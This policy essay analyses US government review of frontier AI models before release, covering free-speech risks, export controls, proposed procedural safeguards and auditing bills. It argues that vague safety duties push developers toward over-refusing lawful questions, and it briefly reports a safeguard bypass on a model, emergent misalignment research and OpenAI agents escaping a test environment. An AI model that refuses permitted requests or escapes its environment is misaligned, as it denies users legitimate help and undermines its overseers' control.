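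It is hard to prove that government pressure caused a company to restrict speech, as *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) shows. Two states and five social-media users complained that Biden administration officials had pressed platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Supreme Court rejected the case six to three because the plaintiffs lacked standing, meaning a sufficient personal stake to sue. They couldn't show that pressure from a particular official had led a platform to restrict their posts. The platforms had their own reasons to moderate and had begun doing so before much of the contact. *Artificial Intelligence Regulation Threatens Free Expression* (Inserra, 2024) quotes the Court's acknowledgement that officials "played a role in at least some" of the platforms' decisions.

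A developer that received a demand would have standing, since it would know who had made the demand and what they wanted. But it might prefer to make a small change and launch on time rather than sue. Its users would have a reason to object but almost no way to prove why the model had changed. If a chatbot became more polite about the president after an update, a user could not tell whether an official had asked for the change, the company had wanted to please customers, or the training had produced it by accident. Academics who lost access to a model for cryptography research would face the same difficulty if the company described the restriction as its own policy.

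A company that proves coercion might still not collect damages. In July 2025 the Second Circuit held that Vullo was immune from the NRA's claim because the law had not been clear enough when she acted. The Supreme Court's decision makes that defense harder for later officials to use, and immunity from damages does not prevent a court from ordering an official to stop the coercion.

### The order against "woke AI"

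The Trump administration has openly tried to influence the political content of AI models through its purchases. On 23 July 2025 Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". Michigan Public's *Trump's new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies* (2025) reports that he attacked "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models at the signing. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) summarises two principles that language models must follow before agencies can buy them. "Truth-seeking" covers accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. "Ideological neutrality" means that a model should not favour what the order calls ideological dogmas, such as diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI).

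The government has wide freedom to choose what it buys. An agency that wants a chatbot to answer tax questions can require that it not lecture users on race or the virtues of tax cuts. EFF accepts this, but argues that officials must not use their purchasing power to shape which services and information everyone else can get. The Supreme Court made a similar distinction in 2013, when it struck down a requirement that groups receiving federal money to fight HIV abroad adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The government could control how the groups spent its money, but it could not use that money to dictate their beliefs in general.

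The line is harder to keep with AI. A developer can make a separate version for the government, but selling everyone the same model is cheaper, so EFF expects changes made for federal contracts to reach ordinary users. If a company makes such a change voluntarily, a user who objects would have trouble holding the government responsible in court.

Groups with different politics dislike the order. Brookings, a centrist think tank, calls it a "largely undefined" ideological filter that raises serious First Amendment concerns. R Street, which generally welcomed the administration's AI plan, worries that the order is government overreach and could undo some of the plan's benefits. Both object that "neutral" has no agreed meaning on the most disputed subjects. An official could decide that a model is ideological because it describes climate change as mainly man-made, even though that description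 follows the scientific literature.

The order covers federal purchases, not releases, but NIST is involved in both the wider policy and the review of models. The AI Action Plan, published the same day, directs NIST to remove misinformation, DEI and climate change from its guidance on AI risks, as a former official complains in Route Fifty's *Trump’s order to remove ‘woke’ AI from government may have ‘downstream impacts’* (2025). CAISI is part of NIST, and in September 2025 it published an evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models that measured, among other things, how often they repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives. That is reasonable information to give American customers, and CAISI didn't block anything, but the evaluation also shows that government testers already know how to score the political content of a model's answers.

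### The budget office's memo

On 11 December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget issued memo M-26-04 on how agencies should apply the order. *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026) explains that vendors must give agencies enough documentation to judge a model's risks, and users a way to report answers that break the two principles. Agencies should change existing contracts only "to the extent practicable".

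Hickok thinks the memo is too weak because vendors largely assess themselves, complaints go to the vendor instead of the government, and most leading developers already had contracts when the memo appeared. Her example is Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company xAI. A coalition that included her organisation told the budget office that Grok had produced Holocaust-denial talking points and claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, but the government kept expanding its use of Grok. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had told a Senate subcommittee that the repercussions for selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh", but Hickok found no sign of them.

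She wants stricter enforcement and EFF objects to the order's aims, but both complaints describe the same weakness. When a standard is vague and officials rarely enforce it, they can ignore a friendly company's failures and still use the standard against a company they dislike. Nothing public shows that they have used this memo that way. Trump called Anthropic "woke" when he announced the Pentagon's sanctions on the company, but those sanctions relied on other laws.

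The administration's stated policy opposes coercing private speech. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to stop federal agencies from pressing AI providers to alter content for partisan or ideological reasons, and to give Americans a way to seek redress, according to the Office of Rep. Harriet Hageman's *Rep. Hageman Introduces Bill to Hold Federal Employees Accountable for AI Censorship*. A company facing a political demand from a reviewer could cite that request to the White House, though the request would not be legally binding.

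### The same charge against the Biden administration

Republicans had earlier accused Democrats of using AI policy to control speech. In December 2024 the Republican majority on the House Judiciary Committee and its subcommittee on the "weaponization" of government published a report on the Biden administration. According to Hageman's office, it found that the administration was funding AI censorship tools and coercing developers to suppress content. A report from the Senate Commerce Committee accused the cybersecurity agency CISA of becoming a social media censor and warned that officials were now "setting their sights" on AI. It recommended that Congress make agencies' communications with private companies more transparent.

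Part of this charge has support outside Congress. Inserra writes that the National Science Foundation funded academics to develop AI tools that social-media companies could use against misinformation and hate speech. He also argues that Biden's 2023 order on AI and similar official statements pressed developers to adopt particular values. But funding academics to build a moderation tool does not force a company to use it, and an order that refers to equity in general terms falls short of threatening a developer. The evidence that officials pressured social-media platforms is stronger than the evidence that they pressured AI companies, and in *Murthy* even that stronger evidence did not establish the plaintiffs' standing.

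The reports came from the president's political opponents, as do many of the complaints about Trump. They still show that distrust of political pressure on AI companies does not depend on who is in office. A Republican who believes the 2024 report has good reason to worry about giving the next Democratic president the power to review models in secret, and a Democrat who fears Trump's reviewers should want limits that also bind their successors.

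### Political demands during model reviews

There is no publicly documented case of a US official demanding a change in a model's political content during a pre-release review. The known requests concerned hacking skills, safeguards, timing and customers. Lutnick's dispute with Anthropic ended with a new filter against one hacking technique. OpenAI says it made many changes to GPT-5.6 while officials tested it, but has not described them all. VandeHei's account of models that officials rejected or pulled back does not mention political content.

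This absence is only moderately reassuring. The review has been running for about six months, its records are almost entirely secret, and a company that gave in would not want to publicize it. But reporters have learned a good deal about the review from people inside the companies, and a demand to make a model friendlier to the president would be a remarkable story. Officials have probably made few such demands so far, if any.

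A political demand might also be hard to recognise. Mark and Scher contrast tests for dangerous skills with the censorship built into DeepSeek's R1 model, which changes the subject when users ask about the Tiananmen Square protests. These extremes are easy to tell apart, but Mark and Scher also cite research showing that safety training can accidentally shift a model's political leanings, and that training a model to write insecure code can make it malicious in unrelated conversations. A fix requested purely for safety could therefore have political side effects, and a reviewer with a political purpose could describe the demand as a safety fix.

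### How vague safety duties can suppress lawful speech

Developers may also remove lawful speech that no official has asked them to remove. The Cato Institute calls this "collateral censorship" in its analysis of a draft House bill under which licensed auditors would check developers' safety practices. A company could face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day for some breaches, and the auditors would have reasons to be strict. The company would face no penalty for refusing a harmless question, so if it is unsure what the law requires it to refuse, it will refuse more than it has to.

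Suppose a nurse asks a chatbot which drug doses are lethal, so that she can avoid a mistake. Any pharmacology textbook has the answer. But a developer has an incentive to block that answer if it expects an auditor to count dangerous answers and knows that nobody will count unhelpful ones. Developers could block answers about extremist movements, drug policy or the history of chemical weapons for the same reason, even if no official cares about the user's opinions.

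Cato has not shown that the bill would have this effect, and it concedes that the draft creates no major new challenges for speech. Companies also lose customers when their models refuse too much, which limits the problem in a competitive market. Inserra himself writes that an annoyed user is a few clicks from another product. Competition limits the problem less if every leading developer answers to the same reviewers.

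Fable 5 is a small, real example. Anthropic's new filter kept some lawful answers from programmers, and the government may never have asked for this. Blocking a hacking technique may well have justified the loss. For vaguer dangers, Cato would have Congress require neutral standards that allow content to be suppressed only to prevent a short list of catastrophic harms, so that a developer could tell which answers it was free to give.

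## Safeguards proposed for a government reviewer

Neutral standards are one of ten limits that critics have proposed for officials who review AI models. Some supporters of such limits also want the government to be able to stop a release. Anthropic repeated on the day Lutnick restricted its models that the government should have that power under a statute that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A few days earlier, Amodei had asked in *Policy on the AI Exponential* for "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions", wording close to CDT's warning. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which favours regulation, also wants control over releases to follow rules.

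| Safeguard | Who has proposed it | Abuse it would prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Authority from Congress | Londoño, Center for American Progress, Anthropic | Officials stretch an old law to cover AI models |
| Published criteria limited to named severe harms | Amodei, Londoño | Officials treat an unrelated complaint as a security problem |
| Ban on judging viewpoint | Cato Institute | Officials ask for friendlier answers in return for approval |
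| Deadline after which release is allowed | De Mooy | Officials stall a model without ever refusing it |
| Written reasons | De Mooy, Londoño | Officials change their explanation later |
| Equal treatment of comparable models | Frazier, EFF | Officials hold a critic's model and clear a rival's |
| Disclosure of official contacts | Republicans on the Senate Commerce Committee | Officials make demands by telephone |
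| Appeal to a court | Center for American Progress | Officials have the last word on their own decisions |
| Notice to Congress, or a congressional override | Center for American Progress, De Mooy | A president acts without the other branches knowing |
| Expiry date | De Mooy | An emergency power becomes permanent |

### Authority, criteria and viewpoint

A statute would help only if it were specific. If Congress let officials hold back any model that posed a "national-security risk", companies would be worse off than now, because they could no longer argue that officials lacked the authority. The president could also veto a law that limited his own discretion, and Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to override him. Londoño counts on the veto to keep the law light, but the president could also use it to protect the powers Londoño wants to limit.

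Amodei would limit the blocking power to four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that speeds up the other three. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of the company's legislative framework, would apply the rules only to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, by developers with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. Officials can't easily reinterpret these numbers to target a particular critic. The list of dangers leaves more room for interpretation, because every leading model now helps with AI research and the fourth danger could therefore cover all of them.

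Published criteria would also have to specify how much help a model must give an attacker before officials can act. Any list of dangers would include cyberattacks, but the June dispute was about whether a narrow way past Fable 5's safeguards justified a recall. Anthropic said that applying that standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases.

A ban on judging a model's viewpoint would address Loesel's fear, expressed for the James Madison Institute, that officials would hold models hostage "for political concessions". It would make demanding such concessions unlawful in itself, so a company wouldn't also have to prove coercion. The company would still have to prove that officials made the demand. A judge can strike out a written condition about tariffs or immigration, but not a hint made over the phone. MBHB's *Constitutional Collision*, a law firm's analysis of the White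 House's legislative proposals, also warns that plaintiffs may struggle to link officials' actions to a model's specific output.

### Deadlines and written reasons

De Mooy wants a maximum review period, after which the developer may release the model. To extend it, officials would have to name a legal authority and explain why it applied. Every review would end in one of five ways: release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a short delay to collect more evidence, or a restriction under a named law. That would answer Jain's question from May about what happens after a bad result.

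US drug law, which libertarians usually cite as a warning, already lets human trials go ahead by default. A company may start testing an experimental drug on people 30 days after it files its plans unless the FDA orders a "clinical hold", which the agency must explain in writing.

Officials can get around a deadline by pausing it. In a large American merger, the companies may go ahead after 30 days unless the antitrust agencies ask for more documents, which can extend the review by months. De Mooy's short delay for more evidence could work the same way unless the law limited how often officials could use it. With a firm deadline, however, a dangerous model could go on sale because an understaffed agency ran out of time, which is plausible given that CISA has lost a third of its staff.

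Requiring written reasons would commit officials to one explanation for a restriction. De Mooy wants them to state the evidence, the standard and what the developer must do to get the restriction lifted, with only narrow redactions. Lutnick's June letter contained none of this. But an official with a bad motive could still write a good memo, and it might even be accurate, because nearly every model has some weakness that a tester could honestly report.

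### Comparisons, contacts and Congress

Comparing models is the best way to expose a reason that is accurate but applied selectively. This is difficult because no two models are identical and their scores are secret. An agency's inspector general, its internal watchdog, could compare the classified files. De Mooy gives inspectors general the smaller role of being told when reviewers fail to report. The president can remove inspectors general, as Trump did with more than a dozen in January 2025, so they are a weak guard against the president's own wishes.

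A contact rule would require officials to log each request they make of a developer. The Federal Communications Commission has a similar rule for lobbyists, who must generally file a public summary of any meeting about a pending rule within two business days. A log would have included the request that OpenAI limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners. It would not include messages officials sent through an investor or a mutual friend, and some entries would have to stay private until launch to protect trade secrets.

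De Mooy also proposes publishing yearly figures on how many models officials reviewed, how long the reviews took and how each one ended. *Cato's Londoño* (Cato Institute, 2026) objects that unpublished results can't reassure the public, and raises the question of whether a developer that made a false safety claim would still be liable after government approval. Congress would need to settle the liability question before companies began advertising that they had passed review.

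The Center for American Progress suggests that Congress might be able to override a restriction. Since a 1983 Supreme Court decision, Congress has had to pass a law to do this, which the president can veto. In 2019, for example, both houses voted to end the emergency Trump had declared at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the measure and the House failed to override the veto. A stronger version would end each restriction after a set time unless Congress voted to extend it, though a restriction on a dangerous model would then expire if Congress deadlocked.

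*Say no to veto*, a free-market opinion article in the Washington Examiner about export decisions, argues that a congressional veto would add political volatility and that hearings and classified briefings are enough. But notice alone did not stop Hegseth, who had to explain one of his designations of Anthropic to congressional committees.

De Mooy's expiry date would take effect if the reviewers repeatedly failed to report, which would send the question back to Congress. This could backfire if the whole statute lapsed, because companies would lose the deadline and the right of appeal, while officials could still use export controls and pressure companies informally. It would be safer for only the power to restrict models to expire and for the protections to stay.

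### What a delay costs

Dean Ball, who helped write the administration's AI Action Plan, argued in June that developers recover much of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink. "Every week of delay" shortens that period, he wrote in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). Ball has an interest in the matter because he moved to OpenAI, which the delays affect (The Cognitive Revolution, *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*). But his point is hard to dispute in a market where a better model appears every few months.

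If a model earns most of its revenue in its first four months at the frontier, a 30-day delay uses up about a quarter of that time. For a model that would have earned $1.2 billion at a steady rate over those months, the delay costs $300 million. *Out of Control*'s estimate implies a lower figure, 7 to 10 per cent, because it spreads the delay over the model's whole life, including the months when it earns little.

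The company loses this money for good because its rivals decide when the four months end. If they release something better on 1 June, a model that went on sale a month late has a month less at the top. A delay does the most damage when it is selective. If officials held every company's models for 30 days, the rivals would be late too, and each company would lose much less.

A delay can cost a company $300 million without any accusation, whereas the government would normally have to prove that the company broke a law to fine it that much. Companies can reduce the loss by submitting a model early, while they finish other work, but the August framework encourages them to submit something close to the final product. The threat of delay also affects companies that officials never delay. In R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation*, Chilson and Thierer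 predict that unexplained export controls will lead developers to "slow-walk new models".

### An invented case

Halyard is an invented AI company whose chief executive has gone on television to criticise the president's tariffs. Its new model has the same hacking score as one from a rival, Corvid, which released its model to the public 15 days after submitting it. Halyard expects to earn $10 million a day.

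Under the present programme, Halyard gives the agencies access on day 1. On day 20 a tester finds a trick that bypasses the model's safeguards on a few tasks. An official calls to ask for a stronger filter, and Halyard supplies one on day 26, but nobody replies. After the 30 days run out, the official says that several agencies are "not comfortable" and suggests a longer period with trusted partners. Halyard's lawyers remember Lutnick's letter to Anthropic and advise the company to agree. The model goes on sale on day 60, which is 45 days slower than Corvid's and costs Halyard $450 million.

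Halyard can't tell whether anyone punished it. The tester was honest. The official who ignored the new filter may have been overworked or seen the television interview. The company has no written decision to challenge and can't see Corvid's results, and it agreed to wait.

Suppose Congress has passed a statute with all ten safeguards, and the 30 days include the partner phase. Halyard knows from the published criteria that a bypass counts only if it gives substantial help with a listed harm. The call on day 20 is logged. On day 30 the officials must choose an outcome or allow the model's release, so they order a 14-day delay to test the filter and record their reasons. Halyard appeals. The judge reads both companies' files and finds that officials let Corvid release a model with a similar weakness, subject to a condition. On day 37 she cancels Halyard's delay.

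Halyard's review still takes 22 days longer than Corvid's, which costs Halyard $220 million. The safeguards save it $230 million, about half of what it would have lost without them. Of the remaining loss, $150 million comes from the first 30 days, when officials met every deadline but took twice as long as they had with Corvid. The equal-treatment rule forbids this delay unless they had a good reason, but a court can't restore the lost time. Published review times would show a pattern of such delays only after multiple cases.

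The judge might also have found that Corvid's bypass unlocked far less than Halyard's, and she would then have upheld the delay. Under the present programme, neither Halyard nor the public would ever find out that the delay had nothing to do with Halyard's politics.

### Judges, secret evidence and reluctant plaintiffs

Halyard's judge is bolder than most. In September Katsas accepted the Pentagon's view of the risk from Claude, and a law that only allows an appeal would leave other judges free to defer in the same way. Congress can tell judges to decide a question afresh, but they may be reluctant to do so. In 1974 it let them check for themselves whether the government had properly classified records requested under the Freedom of Information Act, but they have mostly continued to accept the agencies' explanations.

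Courts have partly solved the problem of secret evidence. After President Obama ordered a Chinese-owned company to sell its wind-farm projects near a Navy training area in Oregon, the D.C. Circuit held in 2014 that the company should have been allowed to see and answer the unclassified evidence first. But in an AI case, the most important test result is likely to be classified. Lawyers with security clearances could read it on the company's behalf, but the executive branch grants those clearances. In 2025 Trump ordered agencies to suspend the clearances of lawyers at several firms he had quarrelled with, and the firms had to sue to get the orders struck down.

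Many companies would never go to court, because they will need the same officials' goodwill for their next model. Even Anthropic, which had sued the Pentagon, negotiated over the export controls, and a customer sued instead. Congress could make it easier for customers to sue. It could also make officials seek a court's approval for any longer delay, as *Freedman* required of film censors, so that the company wouldn't have to start the case. Deadlines, logs and published statistics also help because they apply whether or not anyone complains.

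### Export controls, contracts and other routes

Even if a statute limited officials' power to review models, they could use a different power. The Brennan Center points out that the June order gave the Commerce Department only a consultative role in developing the classified tests, yet within two weeks the department claimed broad authority over access to models. In July Londoño wrote that to retaliate against an AI company whenever it wishes, an administration needs only some legal tool, such as export controls or a supply-chain-risk designation.

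Londoño returned to the subject in October. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), he called the White House's accord with the companies in many ways a positive step, but said it left other questions unanswered. The White House has since published dated pledges under the accord, all of them made by companies. A week after that article, he argued in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI* that the lack of limits on the government's power to sanction developers put constitutionally protected expression at risk. The October argument is the better guide for Congress because it covers sanctions in general, whereas a law about reviews would not have affected either of Anthropic's disputes.

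The most direct proposal comes from the Center for American Progress, which wants disclosure, access to the courts and a possible congressional override to apply to any restriction on a model "regardless of the authority used". This would change export law considerably. De Mooy describes written notice and appeal as minimum rights in other regulated fields, including export controls, but this overstates the protections in export controls. Congress exempted them from the usual rulemaking procedures and the usual court review of agency decisions, which is one reason EFF's description of them as "uniquely susceptible to abuse" is fair.

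Closing that route alone might lead officials to try sanctions law. The Harvard Law Review essay on Fable notes that the Treasury already restricts some cloud services to Russia under the president's emergency economic powers. It argues that this legal basis is even weaker than the one Lutnick used, partly because the emergency statute protects "informational materials". But a weak legal basis was enough to take Fable 5 offline for 19 days. A law that listed the forbidden routes could always miss one, so Congress would do better to cover any federal order that stops a developer from offering a model to its ordinary customers. The law would need careful wording so that officials didn't have to follow the same procedure to stop someone from sending a model's weights to a foreign army.

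Orders such as export bans and blacklistings could all be subject to requirements for written reasons, equal treatment, notice to Congress, court review and an expiry date. A review deadline could not apply to them, because they may come long after a model's release. Purchasing is the hardest power to limit. Congress could require an agency to justify barring a company from federal work, but it could hardly make a general buy a model he doesn't trust. None of these safeguards would stop a president from attacking a company on social media and frightening its customers.

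### What the safeguards cost in an emergency

The administration says speed was essential in June. A senior official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours", according to IAPP. Even if officials were wrong about Fable 5, they might be right next time. If someone published a trick on a Friday evening that removed all of a model's safeguards, and ransomware gangs started using it against hospitals, it would be indefensible to require a hearing before anyone could switch the model off.

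A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but it generally lapses after 14 days unless the judge extends it. Congress could similarly let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model immediately, but require brief written reasons within a day and a judge's approval to continue the suspension beyond a week. Under that rule, Lutnick's order of 12 June would have ended on 19 June unless he had persuaded a judge that the danger was real. The last of his restrictions ended on 30 June.

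A log and a page of reasons would take almost no time in such a crisis. Comparing the model with its rivals takes longer, so officials could do it during the week. The list of named harms is a bigger problem because the next emergency may involve a harm that isn't on it. Adding "or any other serious danger" would bring back the vagueness the list was meant to remove. Congress could instead allow only the one-week suspension for dangers not on the list. At Halyard's $10 million a day, a false alarm would then cost the company $70 million, a large loss but much less than the $450 million it lost when no one was required to make a decision.

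## Bills and outside auditors as alternatives to White House control

Several bills that members of Congress wrote in 2026 would limit how officials can act on their judgement of an AI model and give some of that judgement to others. The bills would have private auditors examine AI developers, and a draft that Anthropic circulated would let only a judge block a model. These approaches appeal to people who fear political punishment because a president cannot dismiss a private auditor or a federal judge.

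In June 2026 the Supreme Court ended the legal protections that had kept presidents from removing agency officials at will, so the president can now dismiss almost any of them. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis from the Canary Institute, concludes that creating an agency by statute is about the only way Congress can still make it durable. Its example is the Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major hacks under an executive order, not a statute. The government dissolved the board by memo in January 2025, in the middle of an investigation. The ruling weakens the Brennan Center's hope for an independent authority, because Congress could create one but could not stop a president from replacing its leaders.

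### Regulating developers instead of models

Before he joined OpenAI, Dean Ball made two proposals that many of these bills resemble. In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, he and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, argued that rules for frontier AI should apply to companies, for example those that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The usual alternative is to regulate each model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Computing thresholds go out of date, and much of the danger depends on how a company behaves, including how well it guards its model weights and what it does with models it never sells. A rule about how OpenAI runs its tests would have applied to the Hugging Face breach, which a check before release would have missed.

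Regulating companies rather than individual models also reduces officials' leverage. A reviewer who examines one model has the most power just before its launch. An inspection of a whole company can happen at any time of year, and an official who drags it out wastes the staff's time but doesn't delay a product. The drawback is that a law for the largest developers applies to only about five companies, all known to officials.

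Ball's other proposal would have the government certify private auditors to check whether each developer keeps to the safety plan it has published. In the version he described in 2025, participation would be voluntary, and companies that took part would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. If a developer's plan promised to test every new model for its ability to attack power grids, the auditor would check whether the company ran the test, whether the test was any good, and what the company did about the result. Because the company writes the requirements, an official with a grudge would have little chance to add one halfway through.

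The weakness of auditing a company against its own plan is that the company can promise very little and still pass. It could also respond to a harsh audit by weakening next year's plan. Someone outside the company has to set a minimum, and in most of the bills that is again a government official.

### Verification organisations in the Great American AI Act

The Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft, appeared in early June 2026, the same week as Trump's order. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, sponsored it. The draft would require developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year to publish a safety framework, according to a news report carried by ArcaMax. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that it would also give CAISI a statutory basis and a director appointed by the Commerce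 Secretary. Federal testing of models would stay voluntary, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

Independent verification organisations (IVOs), private auditors that the government licenses, would carry out the compulsory part. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* describes the procedure in what appears to be the June version. The government sets the standard. The IVO monitors a developer's risks continuously and reports to CAISI at least twice a year. If the IVO concludes that a model is unsafe to launch, the US attorney general or a state's attorney general can go to court to stop the launch, and a judge would decide the case.

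The article also gives reasons not to simply pay CAISI to run the tests. Many dangers have no good tests yet, and nobody knows how much testing is enough to call a model safe. Competing auditors might invent better methods faster than one agency would. Capitol Releases quotes Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes the idea, as wanting "a competitive market of independent verifiers" who answer for real-world outcomes. But the lack of good tests and agreed standards also makes an auditor's verdict hard to check, so a lazy auditor's report may look much like a careful one's.

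The draft's critics mostly objected instead to a clause that would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models for three years. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but harmful on balance because of that clause. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Roll Call much the same (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Groups representing industry, civil society and labour all opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

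The Cato Institute worried about collateral censorship, but it was milder about the draft than its attacks on an "FDA for AI" might suggest. Its analyst Londoño wants federal law to override state law, so the libertarians and the safety groups wanted opposite changes on that point.

### What FRONTIER added in July

On 23 July Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the core of the draft as a bill, H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act. Obernolte said it "focuses oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The Canary Institute's analysis sets out three tiers:

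| Developer | Threshold | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Trains a model with more than 10^26 operations | Transparency reports and incident reports |
| Large | Also has $50 million in revenue and spends $1 billion on AI development over 36 months | The same, plus a published safety framework, a yearly independent audit and public registration |
| Very large | The same tests at $5 billion and $10 billion | The same, plus a licensed IVO that assesses the company continuously |

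A developer would have 72 hours to report a serious incident, down from 15 days in the June draft. Incidents include theft of a model's weights and loss of control over a model, even if nobody is hurt. According to the analysis, loss of control covers any model that breaks out of its test environment. Under that reading, OpenAI would have had to report its agents' escape within days, though a legal deadline doesn't help if a company misses its own warnings.

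Section 8, the bill's larger change, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model, including one a company uses only internally. The Secretary would first have to find in writing that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as a single incident causing at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. An IVO that finds such a risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the department. A first order would last 45 days and a final order 90, and each renewal would require a new finding. The developer would get a quick hearing at which the government carries the burden of proof, and the Secretary would have to lift the order once the risk has passed.

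This is much closer to what critics have asked for than anything in the June order. It includes authority from Congress, a short list of severe harms, written reasons, a hearing and an expiry date. It would also be hard to use for political ends. An official who objected to a model's views on tariffs, for example, would have to argue that those views could kill 50 people. Lutnick would have struggled to write such a finding about Fable 5 when the evidence was a bypass that exposed a few minor flaws.

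The harm to an innocent company could still be large. A provisional order followed by a final one can keep a model off the market for 135 days, which is 30 to 44 per cent of its commercial life by *Out of Control*'s estimate of how long a model lasts. A developer that ignored an order would face a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day. The maximum for one violation is nearly three-quarters of daily revenue for a company that earns $5 billion a year, but only about 7 per cent for one that earns $50 billion. Wilful violations would also be crimes, which even the richest companies could not treat as a business expense.

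Section 8 would also bar any other federal official, including the president, from restricting a frontier model because of catastrophic risk. That would have blocked some of the methods officials used in 2026, but not all. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic relied on rules about technology that might reach foreign military-intelligence services. If a court accepted that as a ground separate from catastrophic risk, he could send the same letter again. The Pentagon could also still refuse to buy from a company it disliked.

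The July bill also seems to give the first decision to a cabinet member, rather than to a judge as in the June procedure. Auditors would supply the Secretary with evidence, but the Secretary could act without it or ignore it. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would run the whole system. The Commerce Secretary would appoint this official without Senate confirmation or a fixed term, so a company that distrusted Lutnick in June would have little reason to trust his appointee more. The bill would provide no money for the office.

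### Auditors whose clients pay them

An auditor that depends on a developer for income has a reason to please it. The July bill would have each very large developer retain its own IVO. The country has about five such developers, so an auditor that lost one as a client would lose about a fifth of the market.

In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million for consulting, and it approved accounts that turned out to be badly misleading. Anthropic's draft bill would let a developer pay its evaluator as long as the payment "is not contingent on the evaluations' results", according to text that Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) quotes from Politico. Andersen's audit fees would have met that condition, but the problem was that Enron could hire a different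 auditor the next year.

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a better rule. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) worked with the state regulator to change this for a random half of the factories they studied. The regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. False reports that a factory met the standard fell by 80 per cent, and the factories polluted less. Measuring smoke is easier than measuring whether a model could help a terrorist, so repeat checks would work less well on AI. Random assignment and a common pool should still work, though with only a few qualified auditors and five clients, there would be few possible pairings.

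The July bill takes a smaller step. It would have the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, report each year on whether the auditors are still independent of the companies. The report could reveal a loss of independence but would not fix it.

Another option is for the government to do the testing. Commenting on a plan from OpenAI, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that with only about five leading developers, government assessment could be faster and more independent than a private assessment industry built from scratch. Here, "independent" means independent of developers, which is what CDT's scale of assessments measures. A government tester is less independent of the White House, so the better choice depends on whether one distrusts developers or the White House more. CDT also warns about badly designed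 audits, so it does not treat private auditors as a cure either.

### Who can take away a licence

The government can also pressure a private auditor through its licence. An official who is not allowed to delay a critic's model could tell the critic's auditor that its licence renewal is in doubt. The auditor might then find more faults or take longer. This would be harder to prove than a direct threat to the developer, because the developer would see only a strict audit, and the auditor would have little reason to sue on a client's behalf. The official could also license a friendly newcomer and let developers know that those who hire it have fewer problems. If an auditor lost its licence, a very large developer that relied on it would be in breach of the July bill's requirement until it found another.

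In June 2002 a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing the investigation into Enron, and that August the firm gave up its right to audit public companies. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then almost all of the firm's 85,000 employees had gone. An auditor depends on its reputation and its licence, so the ruling came too late to save the firm.

Congress could let the government withdraw a licence only for listed reasons and after a hearing, and could keep the licence in force while a judge reviews the decision. It could also assign licensing to a panel that neither the White House nor the companies control, but the June ruling on removals makes it harder to keep such a panel independent.

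If officials can revoke an auditor's licence, they can use that power to pressure developers. Anthropic's draft avoids this problem by having no licence. Auditors instead register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, quotes Bullock's prediction that auditors would then compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Without a licence to revoke, nobody can remove a bad auditor. For the most dangerous models, that is probably a worse risk than pressure from officials, provided the law makes revocation slow and public.

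### Leaving the decision to a judge

In Anthropic's draft, which Politico published in October, a federal court decides whether to block a model. The court can do so only if the model poses a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control. An evaluator that finds such a risk reports it to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. To stop the model, the department must make its own detailed case to the court, which decides every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators.

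That phrase would protect a company from a hostile official better than any other proposal does. It would answer one of the strongest complaints about the Pentagon case, in which the appeals court largely accepted the government's view of the risk from Claude. It would also put the burden of going to court on the government, as *Freedman* did for film censors.

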